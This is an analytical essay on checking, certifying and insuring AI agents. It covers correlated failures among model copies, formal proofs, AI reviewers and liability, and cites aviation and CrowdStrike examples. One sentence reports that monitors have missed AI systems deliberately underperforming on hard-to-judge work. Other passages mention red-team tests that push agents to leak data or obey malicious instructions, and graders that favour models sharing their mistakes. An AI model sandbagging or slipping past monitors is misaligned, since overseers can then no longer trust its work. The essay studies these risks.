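Aviation regulators are replacing some of the missing traceability with evidence about data. EASA proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Under the machine learning guidance it published in 2024, a developer defines the conditions in which the system may operate and shows that the training and test data represent them. For a camera system that finds runways, these conditions might include runway width, sun angle and rainfall. The developer then measures performance on data not used in training, checks that small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the output, and tests the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

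A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, has worked since 2019 on a matching process standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard will initially cover models trained on labelled examples and then left fixed. The EASA guidance covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, and leaves more independent ones for later. These limits make the evidence manageable. Engineers can list most of what affects a picture of a runway, whereas an office agent may receive any email from anyone.

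Certification of AI products outside aviation involves less testing of the deployment context. The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors look at the organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, and it can hold the certificate without anyone testing a particular agent. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025 and links to insurance, is specifically for agents. Independent testers review a company's controls and try to make the agent leak data, obey malicious instructions, invent facts or misuse its tools. They repeat the tests at least every three months.

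Most of that is core verification, so the contractor would not have to pay for the same attacks again but would still have to test stage payments itself. Quarterly tests also suit frequently changing products better than an FAA letter, which lapses with any modification. But if the developer replaces the model the day after a test, customers may rely on the old model's results for almost three months.

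## What follows when every copy has the same flaw?

The thirty people in the hospital group's payments office have different weaknesses. One misreads dates, one transposes digits, and one gets careless late on Fridays. Only some of them slip on any given day, so the office's error count stays fairly steady. Thirty copies of an agent all have the same weaknesses, so they could all go wrong on the morning a big supplier changes its date format.

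Correlated failure means copies fail together more often than independent workers would. The average number of errors stays the same, but the worst days have many more of them.

### The arithmetic of a bad day

Suppose each of n copies has a chance p of failing on a given day, and the correlation between any two copies' failures is r. If r is 0, copies fail independently. If r is 1, they all fail together or not at all. The variance of the share of copies that fail is

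p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula comes from adding n variances of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p), then dividing by n². As n grows, the term containing n shrinks towards zero, but r × p(1 − p) remains no matter how many copies there are.

With p = 1% and 10,000 copies, an average of 100 copies fail each day, however correlated their failures are. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how widely the daily number varies around that average.

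| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the share that fails | Number of independent workers with the same swings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 1 |

If the copies failed independently, more than 150 would almost never fail on the same day. With a correlation of 0.5, about 7,100 could fail on one day in a hundred and about 29 on each of the others. The two cases would cost the same over time if every failure cost the same. But suppliers can usually wait while an office sorts out 100 late payments, whereas thousands of late payments at once could leave some suppliers unable to pay their own staff.

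Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a test, makes the swings ten times as large.

### Programs that failed together

Human errors are not fully independent either. Engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and a vote among the outputs decides each answer. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

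In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes come from a threatening missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They did so on 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

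The shared faults occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

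Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. In the most common shared mistake, a program drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

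Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases, and a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. But the worst groups failed on 419, because at least two of their members had the same fault.

Those results come from one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When one model wrote all five versions, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain.

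### How alike are different models?

Copies of one model do not always make the same mistakes, because a model chooses its words partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between errors on questions with one right and one wrong answer. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 between copies of the same model, depending on the model, and averaged 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.70, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Simulated markets with 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy.

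The models were small, and the questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may make errors more alike than they would be on invoices. But some of the similarity comes from training. In one model, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after it was trained to give answers people prefer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison of more than 350 models, also found that different models make similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

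Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the same link between capability and correlation in models that made trading decisions, but the result is tentative because they tested only seven models. If it holds more widely, more capable models will reduce average harm faster than they reduce the variation in harm. For example, if the failure rate halves from 1% to 0.5% while the correlation doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the variance stays almost the same.

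Similar behaviour helps when the shared judgement is right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices tracked an asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its displayed value. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

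### Better for each firm, worse for all

If a shared tool is more accurate than the alternatives, every firm has a reason to use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that all the firms can end up worse off when they all use it, even if nothing unusual happens. "Monoculture" is a farming term for growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

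In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own reviewer or with a tool that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available.

For example, three applicants might be worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Rankings contain random errors, and small departures from the true order are more likely than large ones. A firm's own reviewer ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the shared tool does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

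| | The other firm uses its own reviewer | The other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own reviewer | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the tool | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by using the tool, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each averages 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would get with their own reviewers. The firm that hires second then has to take the shared list's second choice. With its own list, it would sometimes rank a different candidate first and be able to hire them, which is worth more on average.

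The loss in this example is only about 0.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

A shared flaw may affect applicants more than firms. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and accurate reviewers would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other places to try.

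The theorem does not apply directly to invoices, because two hospital groups that pay their own bills are not competing for the same applicant. But each group still has a reason to buy the best-tested agent and little reason to consider what happens to a supplier if all its customers stop paying on the same day.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers' computers an update meant to detect new kinds of attack. The update required the software to check 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed.

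The mismatch had existed since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests, and the earlier updates of this type, accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. Four of those updates had worked, but like the flights of Ariane 4, their success was no evidence about the mismatch. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists that success among the company's reasons for trusting the next update.

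CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them ran critical services. In *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, the insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that the outage disrupted about a quarter of those companies, including all the airlines, and cost each affected company an average of $43.6 million. Parametrix estimated worldwide losses at up to $15 billion, according to Semafor. These are early estimates. Gorelick (2024) reported that insurance would cover only a small part of the damage.

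Withdrawing the update did not restart machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's first published fix was to start each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected to CrowdStrike again.

### Repairing every copy

An agent's developer can correct a flaw once and send the correction to every copy, which no human profession can do. For example, a hundred hospital groups that together process 2 million invoices a month would need about 2,100 clerks. If a new kind of credit note appeared once in 10,000 invoices, and each clerk got it wrong the first time and learned only from her own mistake, the clerks would make about 2,100 mistakes before they had all learned. Copies of an agent that also got it wrong at first would make about 200 mistakes in the first month, and none after that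 if the developer had corrected the flaw by then. A memo to the clerks would narrow the gap, but some would not read it.

The advantage disappears if the flaw affects everyone before anyone can respond. If a new tax form arrives with every invoice on the first working day of January and the agent misreads it, the copies will get about 95,000 invoices wrong that day. The clerks would have made fewer errors, because many of them would have read the instructions.

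A correction also needs checking. A new rule in the agent's instructions may need only a short test, but a retrained model needs a longer one. Corrections can fail, as when Waymo's cars entered another closed section of freeway after the company had worked on the problem. Correcting an agent does not recover money already lost to a fraudster.

### Releasing in stages

A staged rollout sends a new version to a small group of machines first, and to more only if those have no trouble. CrowdStrike did this with new versions of its main software, but not with updates like the one that failed. It now stages those updates too, pausing after each stage to collect data, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

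A wrong payment may be harder to notice than a crash. If a new version of the invoice agent mishandles one invoice in 1,000, the first group must process about 3,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Someone has to read them all, which costs $15,000 at $5 per invoice. If a hundred hospital groups split the bill, each pays $150, far less than separate tests would cost, provided the others accept the first group's results.

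Staging catches only flaws that appear in the first group. If that group includes no contractors, nobody will learn how the new version handles stage payments. A flaw that depends on the date can pass through every stage and then affect all copies at once. Delay is also harmful when the update fixes something dangerous. CrowdStrike designed its smaller updates for speed because attackers change their methods quickly.

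### What variety costs

Using several models limits the damage any one of them can do, but the benefit depends on the kind of flaw. Two suppliers are unlikely to send out a faulty update on the same morning, so a company that had split its computers evenly between two security products would probably have kept half of them running in July 2024.

Using several models helps less against mistakes that the models share. If k models divide the work equally among a large number of copies, the average correlation is b + (w − b)/k, where w is the correlation between copies of one model and b is the correlation between different models. With Begin and colleagues' averages of 0.68 and 0.40, and a failure rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the share of copies that fail is 8.2 percentage points with one model, 7.3 with two and 6.5 with ten. Those correlations come from questions the models often got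 wrong, so they may be different for rare failures.

A hospital group that used ten models would have to validate all ten, which would cost $500,000 instead of $50,000. It would be cheaper for different firms to choose different models, but then they would have less evidence to share. In the earlier example, a hundred firms shared results on one agent, and each needed 2,752 clean trials if outside trials had a tenth of the weight of local ones. If the firms split evenly among ten models, and results for one model are no evidence about another, each firm would need about 15,800. At $5 a trial, the cost per firm would rise from about $14,000 to $79,000.

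Buyers also have to find out whether two models really differ. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found fewer shared failures among pairs of models that scored as more different in how they generate text. Such a score could help a firm choose which pairs to test, but the firm would still need to test them.

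Such tests become impractical for very rare failures. Two agents that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. By the rule of three, a firm would need 300 million cases without a joint failure to show that joint failures are that rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments therefore cannot justify assuming that multiple versions of a program fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need.

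Some of the variety can come from ordinary software instead of another model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method. It warns that if they all run on one model, shared errors could turn the apparent variety into "a single hidden bet", and recommends adding both other models and programs that follow fixed rules. For the hospital group, the monitor that holds payments to new bank accounts would serve the same purpose, because it does not interpret text the way the agent does.

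## How far can AI do the checking?

Checking is expensive largely because people do it. If AI reviewers could read invoices as reliably as the payments office does, the hospital group could run as many of them as it needed and pay only for the computing. Checking might then stop limiting how much work the group gives to agents. How close AI can come to this depends on what a reviewer needs to tell good work from bad.

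| What a check needs | Example | What it costs to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A payment program never sends money to an account outside the approved list | A little computing |
| A test that runs | Each payment equals the bill minus any credit notes | A little computing |
| An expert's judgement | A roof is finished well enough to release the last 5% of the bill | A surveyor's time, or an AI reviewer of uncertain quality |
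| An outcome that takes years | The roof still keeps out the rain after ten winters | Ten years of waiting |

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof shows by strict logic that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof, which is written in a language such as Lean or Rocq. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that an AI system can safely write nonsense while attempting a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the system has to try again. Once a proof passes, it holds for every copy of the program, and the developer can copy the proof as cheaply as the code.

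Until recently, few developers could afford such proofs. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). It took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Assuming each expert costs $200,000 a year, that is about $460 per line of code.

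In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For each of 239 small test programs built on the libraries, Claude proved that the program would finish normally, with no crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

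*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proof code at 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Nobody could read that much code, but a proof checker makes reading it unnecessary. Still, comparing a few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years overstates the saving. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, whereas a library could pass Anthropic's proofs and still return wrong answers.

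Mathematicians have used the same method on a much harder proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but two months into the review a question from one of the checkers exposed a serious gap, and he didn't publish a corrected proof until 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and took about six billion output tokens to write. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years, and one of them held a five-year grant for it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

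### What a proof leaves to people

A proof checker does not check whether the proved statement is the one that matters. For Fermat's theorem, this was easy to settle because mathematicians had already written the theorem in Lean, and a separate program confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement. No business has an agreed formal statement of "pays suppliers correctly", so somebody has to write one and decide whether it covers what the business needs.

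In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that this work becomes the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. In one of their examples, an AI system had to translate a false claim into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system restricted x to whole numbers, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows logically from an impossible premise, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. They also cite results in which Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics as well-formed, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning.

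The proof may also describe the program wrongly. When AI systems wrote mathematical models of real software, the models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching what the code did. One model of a database program called Etcd closely followed a published paper on the general method and bore little resemblance to Etcd itself.

Developers can reduce this risk by proving things about the machine code that a chip runs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, did this for the security software of Signal, a messaging app. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust the specifications and chip descriptions that the proofs rest on, which come to about 26,000 lines. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one person could read those lines in about 260 hours, but reading the proofs would take more than 30 working years.

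A proof's assumptions still need to be checked against the system where the software runs. Anthropic's proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V chips. A hospital server probably has x86 chips, which are much more common but harder to describe formally. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, so that gap may narrow. Other gaps are easy to overlook. For example, ten agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression program, but kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes bugs later found in a part the proof did not cover and in the Lean software that runs the finished program.

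The hospital group could get a proof for the monitor that holds payments to new bank accounts, showing, for example, that it never releases money to an account outside the approved list without a person's confirmation. The monitor's developer would pay for the proof once, and every customer could rely on it. But each customer would still have to check that every payment goes through the monitor and that a fraudster cannot get an account onto the list. These checks count toward v, the cost of validation and monitoring in each context, but they should cost much less than testing the monitor from scratch.

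No such proof is available for the agent's reading of invoices, because nobody can define in Lean what counts as reading a crumpled delivery note correctly.

### Tests that run

A test covers only the cases that somebody tries, but it is usually easier to write than a proof and costs almost nothing to repeat. Tests work best when failure is obvious, as with a crash. Many business errors are not obvious. For example, a program that subtracts a supplier's discount twice finishes normally but pays the wrong amount.

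A program has a logic bug when it breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A firm may therefore be able to use AI to review code without building elaborate tools first.

How well a model finds bugs can depend a good deal on how a firm frames the task. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, found that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but caught them when asked to construct a proof about the code, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). Trying to prove a property forces the model to deal with every case, including the one where the code fails. People had to choose the property first. In Category Labs'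 *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the main property was that any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay its fee when it runs.

AI can write tests as well as run them, but a single misreading can then make both the work and the test wrong. A model that treats a credit note as an addition to a bill will write a program that pays too much and a test that accepts the overpayment as correct.

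### Adding a second reviewer

When no test can decide whether work is good, someone has to read it. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in the invoices they read, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If p is each reviewer's chance of missing an error and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If the reviewers are independent, r is 0 and the result is 1%. If r is 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The table applies the formula to the hospital group's 400 wrong invoices a month, of which a single reviewer would miss 40.

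| Correlation between misses (r) | Chance that both miss an error | Wrong invoices that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 22 |
| 0.68 | 7.1% | 28 |
| 1 | 10% | 40 |

The 0.4 row uses Begin and colleagues' average for different models, and the 0.68 row uses their average for copies of the same model. If those averages held for invoices, a second copy of the same model would catch 12 of the 40 errors that the first missed, and a different model would catch 22.

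Each added reviewer helps less than the last. If reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them together would miss 1.3% of errors, slightly more than the 1% that two independent reviewers would miss. This calculation uses a common modelling assumption, that the chance of a miss varies from error to error according to a beta distribution. A manager may still find ten approvals more reassuring than two, which helps explain why some economists fear that AI checking will give firms false confidence.

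The reviewers may also resemble the agent that did the work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. The researchers then had some models grade others' answers. One grader, Google's Gemma 2 27B, judged about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models in the study are now old and mostly small, but if the pattern persists, an invoice agent will tend to get its most favourable reviews from the reviewers most likely to share its errors.

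A reviewer's score on one set of errors may therefore overstate how well it will do on another. If the hospital group plants 100 mistakes in old invoices and the reviewer finds 90, it may find a much smaller share of the agent's own mistakes, because it misreads the same unusual layouts as the agent. Real reviewers can also miss more than one error in ten. In one set of results that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written program specifications.

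### Expert judgement and slow outcomes

AI is worst at checking work when even experts find it hard to say what good work looks like. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the experts had a clear and confident preference. Another human researcher would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

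The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs (guessing would get 50%). With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best overall result is hard to distinguish from luck. Fable 5 agreed with the experts more often, 69% of the time, when the two proposals answered different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

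Disagreement among the experts makes such a reviewer hard to train. Before discussion, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their preferences and set aside those not strongly held, and to 77% when only pairs with a large gap in scores were kept. A developer who wants reliable examples of good judgement has to pay several experts to discuss each one, then discard many of the results.

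When work is hard to judge, an AI system can also do it badly with less risk of being noticed, and monitors have missed cases of deliberate underperformance.

The quality of some work becomes clear only after years. Running more copies of a reviewer doesn't shorten the wait, so they have to predict the outcome from what they can see now. *TastyBench* tested this on research papers by asking leading models which of two papers would gather citations faster. The models did badly, though the test's developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of a paper's value. A firm that relies on a poor measure has a similar problem, because a reviewer could learn to predict whether a roof will pass inspection without learning to predict whether it will leak, which the contractor also needs to know.

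### Screening everything and sampling the rest

AI reviewers can save money without replacing people. In a two-stage scheme, an AI screener reads every piece of work, and people read what it flags plus a random sample of what it passes.

Suppose the hospital group's screener costs $0.10 an invoice, the same as the agent. It flags 90% of the 400 wrong invoices and 5% of the 19,600 correct ones, 1,340 in total. The payments office reads all of those and a random 1,000 of the other 18,660, at $5 an invoice, and spots every error in them.

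| Scheme | Invoices people read | Monthly cost of checking | Wrong invoices that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 20,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| People read a random sample | 2,340 | $11,700 | 353 |
| AI screens, people read what it flags | 1,340 | $8,700 | 40 |
| AI screens, people read what it flags and a random 1,000 of the rest | 2,340 | $13,700 | 38 |

With the screener and the sample, the group saves $86,300 a month compared with reading everything, but lets through 38 errors. Reading everything would be worth the extra money only if the average error cost more than about $2,270. Without a screener, a similar amount of human reading lets through nine times as many errors.

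The sample costs $5,000 a month and catches only about two errors, but its main purpose is to measure the screener. Suppose the office finds 200 errors among the flagged invoices one month instead of the usual 360. The agent may have improved and made only 222 errors, of which the screener caught 90%. Or the agent may still have made 400 errors, and the screener caught only half. The number of flags would be about 1,200 in both cases. But the screener would have passed 22 wrong invoices in the first case and 200 in the second, so a sample of 1,000 passed invoices would contain about one error in the first case and about 11 in the second.

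One month's sample gives only a rough estimate of the screener's catch rate. If the office finds 360 errors among the flagged invoices and two in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 99%. After four months, with nine errors in 4,000 sampled invoices, the range narrows to 82–95%. By then the developer may have released a new model, and if the screener uses it, the office would have to start the estimate again.

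Planting known errors is a cheaper way to measure a screener, since nobody has to read the invoices to find out which are wrong. With 300 planted errors, the office could estimate a 90% catch rate to within about three or four percentage points. But it can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so this test won't reveal wording that the screener always passes unless someone has guessed it. A fraudster who discovers such wording can use it on every bill. If he submits ten of these bills, the random sample has a 42% chance of including at least one.

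In Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software, AI flagged possible flaws faster than people could check them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 projects. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Anthropic attributed the backlog to a shortage of people to check the work. The confirmed share may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings. It also doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed. To estimate that, experts would have to search code where the model had flagged nothing.

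A confirmed flaw still has to be repaired. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities.

Small firms have less to gain from a screener because they see too few errors to measure how well it works. If the building contractor's agent also gets 2% of invoices wrong, it makes about eight errors a month. The contractor's bookkeeper would have to read every invoice for a year to estimate a 90% catch rate within about six percentage points. During that year the screener would save her no reading time, and the developer might replace the model three times.

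## Who pays when a copy does harm, and can the risk be insured?

Some of the losses that checking prevents would fall on other people. In the earlier sampling example, the hospital group saved $90,000 a month and let through 360 more errors. If each error costs the group $100 and an unpaid supplier $300, the group loses only $36,000 and comes out ahead, although the errors cost $144,000 in all. If suppliers could make the group pay for their losses, it would have a reason to check more.

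### How much checking the law makes worthwhile

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $10 million, and that every $100,000 a year its developer spends on checking halves that chance.

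| Yearly spending on checking | Chance of a disaster | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm | Expected cost to a developer that has only $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| $100,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $600,000 | $250,000 |
| $200,000 | 2.5% | $250,000 | $450,000 | $275,000 |
| $300,000 | 1.25% | $125,000 | $425,000 | $337,500 |
| $400,000 | 0.625% | $62,500 | $462,500 | $418,750 |

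If p(x) is the chance of a disaster after the developer spends x, and H is the harm, a strictly liable developer minimises x + p(x)H. The sum is lowest where

−p′(x)H = 1

The developer therefore keeps spending on checks until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm. If it spends in steps of $100,000, it stops at $300,000, because the next $100,000 would prevent only $62,500 of expected harm.

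Negligence leads to the same spending if the court sets the right standard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, a developer that spends $300,000 owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway, while one that spends $200,000 has to pay. But a court would rarely know how much a given test reduces the risk from an agent, so it would probably look at what other developers do, or at certificates. Developers would then favour checks that look good in court.

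The economist Steven Shavell also pointed out in 1980 that negligence, unlike strict liability, gives a careful firm no reason to limit how much of an activity it does, because the firm pays nothing for the harm that remains despite its care. If the developer in the example ran ten times as many copies with the same care, and the risk grew in proportion, the remaining harm would rise from $125,000 a year to $1.25 million. The victims would bear all of it under negligence, and the developer would bear it under strict liability.

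### Firms that cannot pay for the worst case

The last column of the table shows what Shavell, in a 1986 paper, called the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $3 million can't lose more than $3 million, whatever a court orders. It minimizes its own expected cost by spending $100,000 on checking, which leaves $500,000 a year of expected harm instead of $125,000.

A negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that meets the standard isn't liable. In the example, a developer will spend the full $300,000 under negligence only if it has more than $4 million, compared with more than $8 million under strict liability.

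Cheap copying probably makes the problem more common. A company with five employees can rent enough copies to handle payments for a hundred hospital groups, while doing the same work with clerks would require a large payroll and the money to meet it. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt even the leading AI companies and leave victims or taxpayers to pay.

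Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign legal responsibility for what an agent does. The law could require each agent to be registered to a person or company that is accountable for everything the agent does. Or the law could treat agents as legal persons, like corporations, that can be sued in their own name. An agent would then need enough assets for a court to seize, since one with only $10,000 could not pay a larger judgment, just as a startup with few assets could not.

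Governments could also require firms to carry insurance, as most do with drivers. If the policy covers the full $10 million and the premium falls as the developer checks more, the developer again has a reason to spend $300,000. If the insurer can't see how much checking the developer does, the premium stays the same either way, and the developer may check even less than before, a problem economists call moral hazard.

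### Developer, deployer or doctor

Courts have had few chances to decide which company pays when an agent errs. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. A Canadian tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded the customer C$812, including interest and fees.

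That was about US$600, so an airline would have to lose more than 80 such cases before a $50,000 validation paid for itself. Most people who lose a few hundred dollars never sue. Small, scattered losses therefore give firms little reason to check, even when the law favors the victims.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant is the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley says Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. It denies discriminating,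 and those rulings did not decide whether it had. The judge allowed a joint case partly because the applicants had all faced the same system, so one set of tools can expose its maker to joint claims from a very large group.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing new rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The directive applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026, so a developer that replaces its model every few months will soon have few versions left under the old rules.

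Courts will be able to order manufacturers to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim. As of September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026). Finland and Sweden had left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, which could make the presumption easier to invoke there.

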